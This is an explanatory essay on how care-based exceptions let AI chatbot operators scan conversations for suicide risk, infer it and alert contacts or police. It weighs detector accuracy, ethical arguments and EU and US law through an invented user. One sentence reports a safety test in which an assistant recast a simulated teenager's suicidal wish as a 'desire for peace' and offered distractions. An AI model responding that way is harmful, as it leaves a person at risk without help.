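# How care-based exceptions expand monitoring powers in AI systems

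## What is a care-based exception to limits on monitoring?

A care-based exception is a clause or practice that permits monitoring, inference or disclosure that other rules would prohibit, because the purpose is to protect someone's health or safety. Privacy laws, professional confidentiality duties and company policies restrict who may read a person's messages, draw conclusions about that person's state of mind, or pass the messages on. Most of these rules allow exceptions for emergencies. In many places, for example, a doctor may disclose a patient's confidential information when a life is in danger.

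Operators of AI assistants have adopted the same arrangement. Altman (2025), the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, argued in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that conversations with AI deserve the protection society gives to talks with doctors and lawyers. He then named exceptions. Software would monitor for serious misuse, and people might review conversations that involve a threat to someone's life or a plan to harm others. Such exceptions allow operators to monitor, but a legislature can also require them to. Hanson, in *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, counts nearly a dozen US states whose new laws require operators of "companion chatbots" to detect suicidal thoughts and connect users to crisis services.

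### From a sentence to a visit

In an invented case, a woman named Ana asks an AI assistant late on a Sunday to help with a letter to her landlord about damp in her flat. Between two requests she types, "Honestly, I don't want to be here any more." She may mean the flat, or she may mean that she wants to die and finds it easier to tell a machine than her sister. Three weeks earlier, in a separate chat, she wrote that she was hardly sleeping.

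An automated detector, software that scores messages for signs of danger, processes the sentence first, but the words alone don't determine whether it should be flagged. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) includes the instructions given to a language model that checked conversations from Ash, a mental-health chatbot. They list "Sometimes I don't want to be here anymore" as an example of distress about a situation, which should not be flagged. They also list almost the same sentence as a veiled death wish, to be flagged if the context suggests that the person means existence itself. The instructions warn that a wrong flag distresses people and damages their trust, but also that people in danger often speak indirectly. In Ana's case, the damp suggests distress about her situation, while the sleeplessness suggests she may mean existence itself, but the system can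 weigh the two together only if it can connect chats three weeks apart.

The assistant answers within seconds, usually before any human has formed a view. It can ask Ana what she means, offer the number of a crisis line, or carry on with the letter. If it asks, Ana can correct a misunderstanding herself without anyone else learning of it, which is a large advantage over anything that may come later. Assistants differ in whether they ask. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) gave four assistants the same opening message from a simulated teenage girl with suicidal thoughts. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 asked about suicidal intent in their first response. Gemini 3.1 Pro, later in its conversation, described a wish to escape through suicide as a "desire for peace" and suggested distractions.

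If the score is high enough, the system may escalate the conversation, which means passing it to a human reviewer. The reviewer reads the surrounding messages and closes the case or sends it further. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that people do this because automated systems may pick up signals of concern without fully capturing intent or nuance. The reviewer can tell from the messages that Ana was writing about damp, but has never met her and cannot hear her voice.

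Notification may follow, in which a message tells a parent or chosen contact that a user may be at risk. Suppose Ana chose her sister as her contact while she was well. This is advance consent, the permission a person gives while well for others to be told or to step in during a later crisis. Her sister can call her and knows things about Ana that no reviewer does.

The company may also make a referral, which means that it reports Ana to the police or emergency services without a legal demand. Chatbots do not call emergency services themselves, according to Police1's *When AI sees a crisis but cannot call 911*, so a referral normally depends on a decision by the company's staff. Police or other responders may then carry out a wellness check, which is a visit to see whether Ana is safe. They may have little more than an address and a short summary. They may be the only people able to reach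 her in time if she is in danger, but the visit, in the middle of the night, is unnecessary if she was only talking about the damp in her flat.

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided suicidal thoughts to the chatbot and kept them from her therapist, her parents and her best friend. She died by suicide. One death cannot establish that a notification would have saved her, but it does explain why many people think a reply in the chat is not enough, since the people best placed to help her did not know what she had told the chatbot.

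### Reading, inferring and disclosing

An exception can grant the power to read, infer or disclose. Ana's case combines these powers, as many policies do, but each affects her differently.

Reading means access to the words, by software or by a person. An assistant has to process Ana's sentence to answer it. The exception covers further access, either by a second system that processes her words for a purpose she did not ask for or by a member of staff. Software can read every message, while people can read only a small selection, but reading by a person is the more obvious intrusion. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a reviewer who felt as if she "read people's diaries for a living".

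Inferring means drawing a conclusion about a person, such as "at risk of suicide", from data that does not state it. Ana wrote eight words about not wanting to be somewhere, but an inference from them may create a record about her mental health that she never wrote and may not know exists. Hanson notes that privacy laws in Washington and Connecticut protect such algorithmic conclusions as health data, so a detector built for safety produces data that those laws restrict. An inference can also outlast the conversation it came from. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes on earlier warning signs that the company keeps for a limited time and that ChatGPT can use in later chats. Such a note could link Ana's sleeplessness to her remark about the flat, which might lead to her rescue or might trigger an alert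 when she was only complaining about damp.

Disclosing means telling someone outside the company. The company can share the user's words or only its conclusion about them. The notice described in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) gives the general reason, that self-harm came up in a worrying way, but leaves out the transcript. Ana's sister would not see what Ana wrote about her marriage or her job. She would still be told that Ana had mentioned self-harm in a worrying way, which is the most sensitive information in the file, even if that conclusion was wrong.

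Permission to use one of these powers does not include permission to use the others. A filter that blocks a dangerous answer has to read the answer but need not conclude anything about the person who asked. A system can also infer risk without telling anyone. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) describes AB 1988, a California bill on companion chatbots that would require an operator to detect "credible crisis expressions", show a warning, and impose a pause after two such expressions within 72 hours. The operator would also have to direct the user to the 988 crisis line, and all of these steps would take place between the chatbot and its user.

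Disclosure can also happen without monitoring. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) raised the possibility of one-click messages to a saved emergency contact. Ana would send the message herself, so the company would not need to judge her state of mind. But a person in acute crisis may not send one.

Ana's consent is limited in the same way. By naming her sister, she agreed that the company could tell her sister about a crisis, but not that it could keep a note about Ana for a year or send the police if her sister didn't answer the phone.

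### Risk to oneself, risk to others and general wellbeing

How far these powers should reach depends on what the exception guards against. If Ana is thinking of suicide, the exception overrides the privacy of the same person it protects, so her wishes matter a great deal, including those she expressed before the crisis. Her age matters too. Altman wrote that OpenAI would try to contact the parents of users under 18 who have suicidal thoughts and, if it could not, would contact the authorities in a case of imminent harm. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had written that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy.

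Now suppose Ana had written that she was going to hurt her landlord. He is not part of the conversation, has not agreed to anything, and cannot guard against a threat he does not know about. Ana's objection to disclosure therefore counts for much less, and the case for telling the police is stronger. OpenAI says it notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. This reasoning is close to ordinary crime prevention and has little to do with care for Ana, so a company that defends such a referral as support for users in distress is giving the wrong reason.

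General wellbeing covers matters such as loneliness, poor sleep and heavy reliance on a chatbot. None of these requires immediate intervention, so the argument from emergency doesn't apply. Concern for wellbeing can support a gentler reply or a suggestion to take a break, but it is a weak reason to tell a relative and almost no reason to tell the police.

The category is also large. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the same share as had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The two groups overlap to an unknown extent, but extending an exception from suicidal planning to emotional attachment could nearly double the number of people it reached while adding few or no people whose lives were in danger.

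Legal definitions can blur the line between danger to oneself and danger to others. AB 1988 has a single trigger, a "credible crisis expression", which a California Assembly analysis explains as a statement that reasonably indicates an intent to harm oneself or others. Combining the two probably does little damage as long as the consequence is a warning and a crisis line number. If a later amendment attached a police referral to the same trigger, a suicidal person would get the response designed for someone who threatens violence.

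### Counting right and wrong alerts

Whether a care-based exception reaches the people it is meant to help depends on how often its alerts are correct. Medical testing has terms for this, which can be explained with a made-up group of 1,000 users.

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Detector flags the person | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Detector does not flag the person | 2 | 931 | 933 |
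| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of a population that has the condition or intention a detector looks for, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the detector flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 931 of 980, or 95%. A false positive is an alert about a non-case, and there are 49 of them. The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, here 18 of 67, or about 27%.

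So a detector that is right about 90% of the people at risk and 95% of everyone else is wrong in nearly three alerts out of four. This happens because so few people are at risk that 5% of everyone else outnumbers 90% of them. OpenAI compares this to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. At OpenAI's estimate of 0.15%, a million weekly users would include 1,500 with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The detector in the table would flag 1,350 of them along with 49,925 others, so fewer than three alerts in a hundred would be correct. Better detectors still have this problem. Stamatis and colleagues measured a specificity above 99% in a sample of 600 conversations, but five of the 11 flags were wrong.

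All these figures depend on what counts as a case. An alert about someone who has suicidal thoughts but will never act on them is correct if the detector is meant to detect suicidal thoughts, but a false positive if it is meant to detect imminent danger. A company can therefore cite a good figure for detecting suicidal thoughts to defend a wellness check, which only imminent danger would justify.

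Someone also has to decide how much evidence justifies a flag. In *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media*, Song, Escobar-Viera and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 several sets of instructions, including an ultra-sensitive one and a sceptical one that required strong evidence. On Reddit posts, the ultra-sensitive version caught nearly all the suicidal posts and the sceptical version about 90%. The results imply that about 55% of the ultra-sensitive version's flags were correct, against 86% of the sceptical version's. On machine-written posts that only hinted at suicide, the ultra-sensitive version caught 99% and the sceptical version 56%. The Reddit labels are crude because they were based on which forum a post came from. Even so, the same model gave very different results depending on how much evidence it was told to require, and that choice decides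 whether a sentence like Ana's is flagged.

Human review can clear many of the 49 people flagged by mistake before anyone calls a relative or the police, but a stranger has to read their conversations to do so. The detector also has to go through the messages of all 1,000 people to find the 20. Ana may move to a drier flat and forget the whole evening, while the detector continues to score everything she writes. The question is when an exception made for care gives lasting power to watch people who are not in danger.

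## Can concern for a person justify watching and reporting them?

The case for a care-based exception starts with a person who is in danger. Suppose Ana did mean that she wanted to die. The strongest argument for reading her messages and telling someone then runs as follows:

1. The harm is grave and near.
2. The detector picks out people who are at risk.
3. The response helps more than it hurts.
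4. Nothing less intrusive would do.
5. Ana's choice is impaired, or she would agree to the intervention on reflection.
6. When all of this is true, others may override a person's privacy to protect her.

The final premise is purely moral. The claims about the detector and the response are mainly factual, so research can test them, although someone still has to decide how to weigh a frightening police visit against a life saved. The remaining premises are partly factual and partly moral. Whether Ana will die without help is a question of fact, even if nobody knows the answer. Ranking a call to her sister as less intrusive than a police visit requires a view about what is wrong with intrusion. A clinician can judge whether depression is distorting Ana's decisions, but how distorted they must be before others may decide for her is a moral question.

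Defenders of the exception need not demand certainty before someone intervenes, because a missed death is far worse than an unnecessary phone call. Let p be the share of alerts that are correct, B the average good that a correct alert does, and C the average harm that a false one does. Intervening does more good than harm when pB > (1 − p)C, or equivalently when p > C / (B + C). If B is 20 times C, the break-even point is 1/21, or about 5%. A detector whose alerts are correct 27% of the time is well above that threshold. But where only 0.15% of people are at risk, fewer than 3% of the same detector's alerts are correct, so intervening would do more harm than good.

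The ratio of 20 is invented, and the real one depends on the response to an alert. Showing a crisis line number in the chat does almost no harm when the alert is wrong, so it can be justified even with a poor detector. A wellness check needs much better evidence. The calculation also leaves out by far the largest group, the people whose messages the detector scored but did not flag.

### Checking on one person and scanning everyone

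Most moral arguments for intervening assume the person intervening has already noticed someone in particular. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may restrain or punish conduct only when it damages the interests of others, a rule now known as the harm principle. When an adult's conduct concerns only himself, others may advise, persuade or avoid him. Mill imagined a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may seize him and turn him back, because "he does not desire to fall into the river". If harm is possible but not certain, the bystander should warn him and let him choose, unless he is a child, delirious, or too agitated or absorbed to reflect.

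The bridge example differs from suicide because the man does not know about the danger. The bystander who stops him gives him what he already wants, whereas Ana may know the danger and want it. Mill never addressed suicide directly. A University of Utah archive entry on *John Stuart Mill* describes the tension he would have faced between his defence of personal choice and his sensitivity to the many ways reason can fail. Ana's case therefore depends on his exception for people who cannot reflect. Without evidence that she cannot, his rule supports little more than a warning in the chat.

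Mill would allow more if she threatened her landlord. He wrote that even a private person who sees someone evidently preparing a crime need not "look on inactive until the crime is committed". But he thought the power to prevent crime was far easier to abuse than the power to punish it, because almost any lawful freedom can be described as making some offence easier.

He did accept one precaution that covers people nobody suspects. He suggested that a seller of poisons might have to record each buyer's name, address and stated purpose, so that a buyer could not easily commit a crime undetected. This register is the closest his chapter comes to general monitoring, but it covers only one kind of sale, and the buyer supplies the information himself. A detector that scores everything Ana writes, including what she says about her marriage, goes much further.

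The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg worked out the exception for impaired choice in more detail. In *Legal Paternalism*, he describes legal paternalism as justifying state coercion to protect people from harm they inflict on themselves. Hard paternalism extends this to fully voluntary choices. Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that soft paternalism, which Feinberg accepted, permits interference only when the choice is less than substantially voluntary. In practice, according to the university teaching notes *Liberty-Limiting Principles, Justifications for Law*, this means stopping the person until she has shown that she is acting voluntarily, without judging whether her choice is wise.

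Feinberg was writing about criminal law, but his reasoning also applies here. It supports asking Ana what she means, and perhaps a call from her sister, but not keeping a record about her once the doubt is resolved. Hard paternalism would permit more, and philosophers have not settled the dispute. Shafer-Landau wrote in *Liberalism and Paternalism* (2005) that Feinberg's case had once convinced him, but he was now less sure. But even a hard paternalist needs some sign that this particular person is about to come to harm, and a user who asks for a soup recipe gives none.

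The duty of easy rescue goes further by requiring people to intervene when they can save someone from grave harm with little sacrifice. A passer-by who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond must help, but she does not have to search other ponds for children in danger. She also bears the burden herself, in wet clothes and a missed appointment. When a company scans a million people to find 1,500, the burden falls mostly on the people scanned, who lose privacy.

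A lifeguard, unlike a passer-by, has to watch every swimmer, including the strong ones, and few of them object. An operator that invites people to confide in its product at any hour is more like a lifeguard than a passer-by, and this is the best argument for scanning everyone. Any user might be one of the few in danger, so all of them could reasonably accept a small intrusion in return for protection. But the argument weakens as the intrusion grows, and scanning intrudes more than a lifeguard does. Swimmers know that the lifeguard is there, and she learns almost nothing about them except whether they are struggling. A detector scans conversations about debts, affairs and illnesses, and the company may keep the results.

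### Information that leaves its setting

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, introduced a theory in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) that explains what may be wrong with an alert even when no stranger reads anything. On her view, people can share personal information without losing their privacy, as long as the information moves in ways that suit the setting in which they shared it.

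In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) describes every such movement of information by five features: the sender, the recipient, the person it is about, the type of information, and the condition on which it passes, such as "in confidence" or "with consent". When Ana asks for help with her letter, she sends information about damp to an assistant, to get the letter written. When the company notifies her sister, every feature changes except the person the information is about: the company is the sender, the sister is the recipient, the information is a suspected risk of suicide, and the condition is the company's own judgement.

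For Nissenbaum, such a change makes the disclosure suspect but not necessarily wrong. That depends on who gains and who loses, which ethical and political values are at stake, and whether the disclosure serves the purpose of the setting. In medicine, her main example, patients who fear that their information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or stay away, which endangers their own health and that of others. Yet she accepts that doctors may sometimes have to pass information to public health officials against a patient's wishes, to stop a disease from spreading. Her theory can therefore support a care-based exception. The main question is whether people will keep confiding once they know about the exception, because it defeats its own purpose if it leads them to hide suicidal thoughts.

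She also asks whether the rules for a piece of data adequately cover what others infer from it, such as that Ana is at risk of suicide.

The theory is harder to apply to a chatbot than to a doctor, because nobody has settled what kind of setting a chatbot is. Diamantis explains in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* that applying the theory to a new technology means finding an older setting that resembles it. A chatbot could reasonably be compared to a doctor, who may disclose in an emergency, to a good friend, who would probably ring Ana's sister at once, or to a diary, which the writer expects no one else to read. Diamantis predicts that uncertainty about which comparison fits would favour companies in court, because they can pay for better arguments. He imagines Google defending the sharing of people's search histories by arguing that it only connects them with relevant experts. An operator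 that passes on signs of distress to connect users with help could argue almost the same thing. The operator might be right, but a court would need evidence that the help arrives and works, and the operator would hold most of it.

### Power that depends on goodwill

Another objection applies even if the company never discloses anything. In an interview with Persuasion, the political philosopher Philip Pettit illustrated it with the Roman example of a slave who has a kind master. The slave can do much as he likes, but only because the master lets him. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, calls this domination. One agent dominates another when it has the power to interfere more or less at will in that person's important choices, such as how she communicates with others. This is true even if the agent never uses the power and she doesn't know about it. Pettit's example is an employer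 who could dismiss an employee for speaking out at election time. Even if the employer lets it pass, the employee can speak only with the employer's permission.

Ana is in a similar position if the company's staff can report her whenever they think best. This is true even if they are kind, because she has only their kindness to rely on. Quentin Skinner, a historian of political thought, went further in an interview with Richard Marshall, arguing that surveillance takes away liberty simply by existing, even if those who hold the power promise to use it only for the common good. People who do not know what may follow from their words are likely to censor themselves. Skinner was speaking of the state, and he conceded that security may require some surveillance. He wanted people to know in advance what the authorities watch, why, and what the penalties are, and he wanted the bodies responsible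 to answer to Parliament.

Niko Kolodny objects that if the mere possibility of interference counts as domination, everyone is dominated, since some group could always band together against them. Pettit replies that an agent that already has the power to interfere differs from one that might acquire it. A company that scores conversations and can report users already has that power, while a company without a detector only might acquire it. Operators have a better defence in Kolodny's own theory, which holds that unequal power is less objectionable when it is limited in scope and easy to escape. Ana can close the app far more easily than she can leave a country. That defence is weaker where the law requires every companion chatbot to have a detector.

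Pettit objects to such power only when the discretion it gives is unlimited. He describes a council that hires life-savers for a beach and gives them plans for particular emergencies, such as a swimmer with cramp in deep water. The life-savers would dominate the bathers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. A company can largely meet this objection by publishing a list of triggers and responses that someone outside the company can enforce, but a clause that lets it disclose whatever it believes necessary for safety would not meet the objection, however good its staff are.

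### Care, control and the person's response

Calling a detector surveillance does not show that it is wrong. Lyon (2022), in *Surveillance*, defines the term as "focused, systematic and routine attention to personal details" and counts protection among its purposes; the word comes from the French for "watch over". Steeves and Jones argue that watching children in this way may be necessary to bring them up. But in *Surveillance, Power and Everyday Life* (2010), Lyon distinguishes one person watching another, often someone they already know, from institutional watching, which is large-scale and increasingly automated. A mother who listens at a bedroom door and a company that scores a million conversations may both mean well, but the mother knows whom she is listening to, and her child can tell her to go away.

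Institutions can also combine help with force. American child protection agencies, for example, can arrange support for a family or remove its children. In *Getting Eyes in the Home* (2020), Fong observed their investigations in Connecticut and interviewed investigators, mothers, and the professionals who had reported them. She found that the professionals mostly reported families to get them help they could not provide themselves, rather than because of imminent danger. Nationally, 95% of the children these agencies investigate remain at home, and the allegations are not substantiated for 83%. The mothers Fong studied nevertheless feared losing their children, and their relations with the services that had reported them suffered.

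Fieldwork in one state shows how good intentions can lower the threshold for reporting someone, because people who see a report as a form of help have less reason to hold back. A reviewer at an AI company who thinks of a wellness check as support could make the same mistake. The fieldwork cannot show how chatbot users will behave.

In *Moral Boundaries* (1993), the political theorist Joan Tronto argues that good care requires more than good intentions: the carer must act, do so competently, and attend to how the other person responds. Tronto writes that someone who claims to care about world hunger but does nothing about it doesn't seem to know what caring means. The requirement to act favours intervention, since a company that detects distress and only records it has not cared for anyone.

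Covert detection does badly on the requirement to attend to the response, because Ana cannot respond to something she does not know about. If a reviewer closes her case, she never gets the chance to explain that she meant the flat, or to say that she minds a stranger reading about it. A paramedic who treats an unconscious patient without hearing from them is still caring for them, but that patient can wake up and complain. Detection can be the first step in caring for Ana if someone then asks her how she is, and the quickest way is for the assistant to ask in the chat. Competence is harder to judge, because Tronto's account gives no figure for how often a detector may be wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* lists ambiguity among critics' objections to care ethics as a whole.

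### When silence is also a choice

A defender can reply to all of these objections that privacy is worth little to someone who dies for lack of help. This is almost impossible to rebut in the case of a person whose life an alert saves, since she can resent the intrusion later only because she is alive. The reply is weaker for the other people whose messages the detector scored, who lost privacy even though their lives were not in danger. It also assumes that the alert would have saved her, which is the factual claim most in need of evidence.

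Defenders add that staying silent after seeing danger is also a choice by the provider. The Tarasoff duty applies similar reasoning to therapists whose patients threaten someone else. The argument is strongest once a staff member has read the conversation and believes that Ana is in danger, because doing nothing then needs a justification as much as calling her sister does. It is a weaker reason to build the detector, since few people blame a postal service for not opening letters to look for signs of despair.

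Unlike a postal service, an assistant answers. If Ana writes that she doesn't want to be here and the reply discusses only the landlord, the company chose that reply by how it built the product. The charge that the company stayed silent is therefore a very strong argument for responding in the chat, but a weaker one for disclosing her message to others, because a company whose assistant asks Ana what she means and offers her a crisis line has not been silent.

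### Agreeing in advance

Advance consent is a middle position between these two sides. While she is well, Ana decides who may learn of a crisis, what the company may tell that person, and what should happen if nobody answers. OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature already lets users make some of these choices. The company then has evidence that Ana agreed, so it does not have to guess that she would agree on reflection. She can also keep the news from a violent partner, or from a mother she has not spoken to in years, whom a reviewer would not know to exclude.

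Requiring people to opt in can limit scanning as well as notification, but only if the company runs the detector solely on those who have opted in. If it scans everyone and notifies contacts only for users who agreed to that, it is monitoring everyone else without their consent.

The hard case is when Ana changes her mind during the crisis and types that nobody is to call her sister. If the company obeys, the arrangement fails when she needs it, but if it calls anyway, it overrides what she wants now. The case for calling is strong if she has been through such crises before and wrote her instructions with them in mind, but weak if she had never been suicidal before and just ticked a box when she opened her account.

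Mill's discussion of binding agreements in *On Liberty* suggests a limit. He thought that people should generally keep their agreements, but that nobody can validly sell himself into slavery, because that would use his freedom to give up all future freedom. Calling a sister Ana chose takes away very little of her freedom, but permanent, irrevocable permission to tell anyone anything is much closer to the contract Mill rejected. He also treated a person's continued willingness as evidence that an arrangement suits him, which is a reason to ask Ana periodically whether she still wants it. A company could let her withdraw at any time but wait a day or two before ending the arrangement, so that a decision made at her worst moment would not take effect immediately.

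Many people will never sign up, and some of those in most danger may have no one they would name. Others have someone they could name but still hold back, like the 29-year-old woman who told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts she kept from her therapist. For these people, a defender of disclosure has to return to the argument from impaired choice and show that each premise is true. Children need a different arrangement because their consent counts for less and their parents already have some authority to watch over them. Advance consent does not cover threats against other people.

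## What do the legal exceptions for health and safety allow?

Legislators and judges have already weighed these arguments for employers, doctors, schools, therapists and the police. Most of the exceptions they wrote are older than AI assistants. A recent exception in the EU's AI Act applies directly to software that infers what people feel.

### Emotion detection at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The Act's explanatory notes give two reasons for the ban. The first is that the science behind such systems is doubtful, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. The second is that workers and students are in a weak position to object, since an employee can rarely refuse a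 camera her manager has installed.

The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published two days after the ban took effect, interpret the exception narrowly. Therapeutic uses qualify only if the system is a medical device with a CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements. Safety means protecting life and health, not preventing theft or fraud. An employer must have an explicit need that follows from the medical or safety purpose and must check whether something less intrusive would work. It must also limit how long the system runs and whom it covers, and it may not use the data for anything else.

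The exceptions allow stress monitoring only where stress creates a specific danger, such as when someone operates dangerous machinery, and even then the employer may not use the readings to assess performance. Using emotion recognition to help an autistic employee is also allowed. General concern for wellbeing does not qualify, so an employer may not monitor stress levels across the workplace on health grounds, and a system intended to detect burnout or depression at work or in education remains prohibited.

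Many defenders of care-based exceptions would find this too strict. Depression can kill, and the Commission lists suicide prevention among the uses of emotion recognition. It also accepts that the technology has benefits in medical care. But a manager who learns that an employee may be depressed controls that employee's pay and job, so the information could easily harm the employee even if the manager collected it to help.

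The ban would not protect Ana if her employer supplied the assistant and it inferred depression from what she typed. Article 5(1)(f) does not mention biometric data, which is data derived from a person's body or behaviour, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking. But the Act's definition of an "emotion recognition system", in a different article, does mention it, and the Commission argues that the ban should match the Act's other rules on emotion recognition. It therefore reads the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data. That includes inferences from the rhythm of Ana's keystrokes, but not from the words she types. Similarly, the ban would cover a voice assistant that judged her mood from her tone, but not one that used only a transcript of what she said.

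This result is odd if the aim is to stop employers guessing at people's states of mind, since a sentence about despair may reveal more than a frown. It is also only the Commission's view. The guidelines are not binding, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide to the ban from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the article differently.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* also points out that the Act's definition of emotion recognition refers to emotions and intentions, but the ban refers only to emotions. This leaves it unclear whether the ban covers a system that infers suicidal intentions from a student's face or voice. The Dutch data protection authority thinks the ban covers intentions too. If so, a school would need to rely on the medical or safety exception to use such a system.

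The ban does not apply at home, where Ana wrote her message. Emotion recognition from biometric data counts as high-risk there and brings other obligations, but the Act does not count inference from text alone as emotion recognition.

### Health data under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to text. Article 9 prohibits organisations from processing data about a person's health unless a listed exception applies. If an AI system infers that Ana is at risk of suicide and records this in a note, the note is data about her mental health. The Court of Justice held in 2022 that Article 9 can cover data that reveal sensitive information only indirectly.

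Not every inferred emotion is health data. The Future of Privacy Forum describes a 2022 case in which Hungary's data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in voice recordings. The authority found that the bank had broken the GDPR, but it treated the results of the analysis as ordinary personal data. A note that a customer sounds angry therefore differs in this respect from a note that she may be suicidal.

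One exception in Article 9 permits processing that is necessary to protect someone's "vital interests", essentially their life, when the person the data concerns is physically or legally incapable of consenting. A hospital can use it to look up an unconscious patient's allergies. Ana is awake and typing, so a company that relied on this exception would have to explain why it could not ask her. The company might argue that despair had impaired her judgement, but suicidal thoughts alone do not make a person legally incapable. The equivalent clause for ordinary personal data does not require that the person be incapable of consenting, so it is easier to use for a threat that contains no information about the user's health.

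The vital-interests exception is even harder to apply to routine scanning, because a detector has to process a message before anyone knows whether a life is in danger, and for nearly every user, no life is in danger. A company that scans for suicide risk therefore needs another justification, such as explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Explicit consent suits an opt-in feature like Trusted Contact much better than a detector that runs on everyone who accepts the terms of service.

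### Patients, pupils and private messages in the United States

The United States has no general federal law like the GDPR, so the exception depends on who holds the information. Doctors, hospitals and health insurers follow the privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). Section 164.512(j) of the rule lets these "covered entities" disclose health information if they believe in good faith that doing so is necessary to prevent or lessen a serious and imminent threat to anyone's health or safety. They may disclose it only to someone reasonably able to prevent or lessen the threat, including the person threatened.

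The rule permits disclosure but does not require it, and it gives professionals broad discretion. HHS, the US health department, explains in *What constitutes a “serious and imminent” threat* that it would not second-guess a health professional's good-faith belief. Family, friends, caregivers and the police may receive the information.

The rule presumes good faith when the belief comes from actual knowledge or from a credible statement by a person with apparent knowledge or authority. A nurse who has spoken to Ana or her worried sister meets that condition. A detector is not a person, so a hospital that acted only on its score might not get the presumption, although the hospital could still try to prove good faith.

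HIPAA also protects some people who seek help. A covered entity may tell the police that a patient admitted taking part in a violent crime, so that they can identify or arrest him. It may not do so under this provision if he made the admission in therapy or while asking for it. Without that limit, someone who wanted to stop being violent would have good reason to avoid therapists. People confide in chatbots for similar reasons, but HIPAA doesn't protect them in this way unless a covered entity is involved.

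The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) normally requires a school to get consent before disclosing information from a pupil's records. Under U.S. Department of Education regulations, a school that determines there is an "articulable and significant threat" to the health or safety of the pupil or someone else may disclose the information to anyone who needs it to protect that person. According to the department's *What does “articulable and significant threat” mean?*, a school official must be able to explain the threat when making and recording the disclosure. If the school had a rational basis for its decision at the time, the department will not substitute its own judgement.

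FERPA balances this deference with limits. The exception lasts only for the period of an actual, impending or imminent emergency and generally does not allow a blanket release of records, according to the U.S. Department of Education's *When is it permissible to utilize FERPA's health or safety emergency exception*. The school must record the threat and who received the information, and a parent or adult student can inspect that record. Recipients may use the information only for the purpose for which they received it.

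The Federal Register's *Family Educational Rights and Privacy* (2008) describes a change that removed the requirement to interpret the health and safety exception strictly and introduced the articulable-threat test. The change gave American schools a kind of discretion that the European Commission wants to deny to employers and schools under the AI Act.

Private messages come under another federal law, the Stored Communications Act, which generally prohibits companies that provide communication or remote computing services to the public from disclosing the contents of their customers' messages. Under an exception in 18 U.S.C. § 2702(b)(8), a provider may disclose messages to a government body if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury to any person requires disclosure without delay. The messages must relate to the emergency,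 but the provider does not need a judge's approval.

Ana's sister is not a government body, so this exception would not allow the company to notify her. But the Act also permits disclosure with the user's consent, which Ana gave when she named her sister. The company may need that consent even if it leaves out the transcript, because the Act defines "contents" to include the substance or meaning of a message, and a notice that self-harm came up arguably conveys both.

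The emergency exception does not require anyone to tell Ana afterwards. The Justice Department must report to Congress each year on the emergency disclosures it receives, but not on disclosures to local police, who would normally carry out a wellness check.

### A therapist's duty to protect other people

These American privacy rules permit disclosure but don't require it, whereas the Tarasoff duty can make a therapist liable for doing too little. The duty comes from a lawsuit by the parents of Tatiana Tarasoff, whom Prosenjit Poddar killed in 1969. According to their complaint, Poddar had told his psychologist at a University of California hospital two months earlier that he intended to kill her. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They held him briefly, then released him because he seemed rational, and nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents.

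In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), a majority of the Supreme Court of California held that parents could sue therapists for failing to protect their daughter from a patient. The duty to protect arises when a therapist determines, or by professional standards should determine, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone else. The therapist must then use reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which may mean warning that person, telling the police or taking other steps. An earlier ruling in the same case had required only a warning, according to StatPearls, a medical reference work.

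People ordinarily have no legal duty to control someone else's conduct or to warn others about it. The majority relied on an exception for special relationships. It held that the relationship between therapist and patient was enough to create a duty, even though the therapists had no relationship with the victim. It compared the therapists to doctors who must warn a patient's family about a contagious disease.

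The American Psychiatric Association and other professional bodies objected that therapists cannot reliably predict violence and are wrong more often than right. The majority answered that it expected only ordinary professional skill from therapists. It called the risk of unnecessary warnings "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives that might be saved. It added that a warning does much less harm to a patient than confinement, for which California required far stronger proof in a comparable case. The break-even calculation likewise requires less evidence for a less harmful response.

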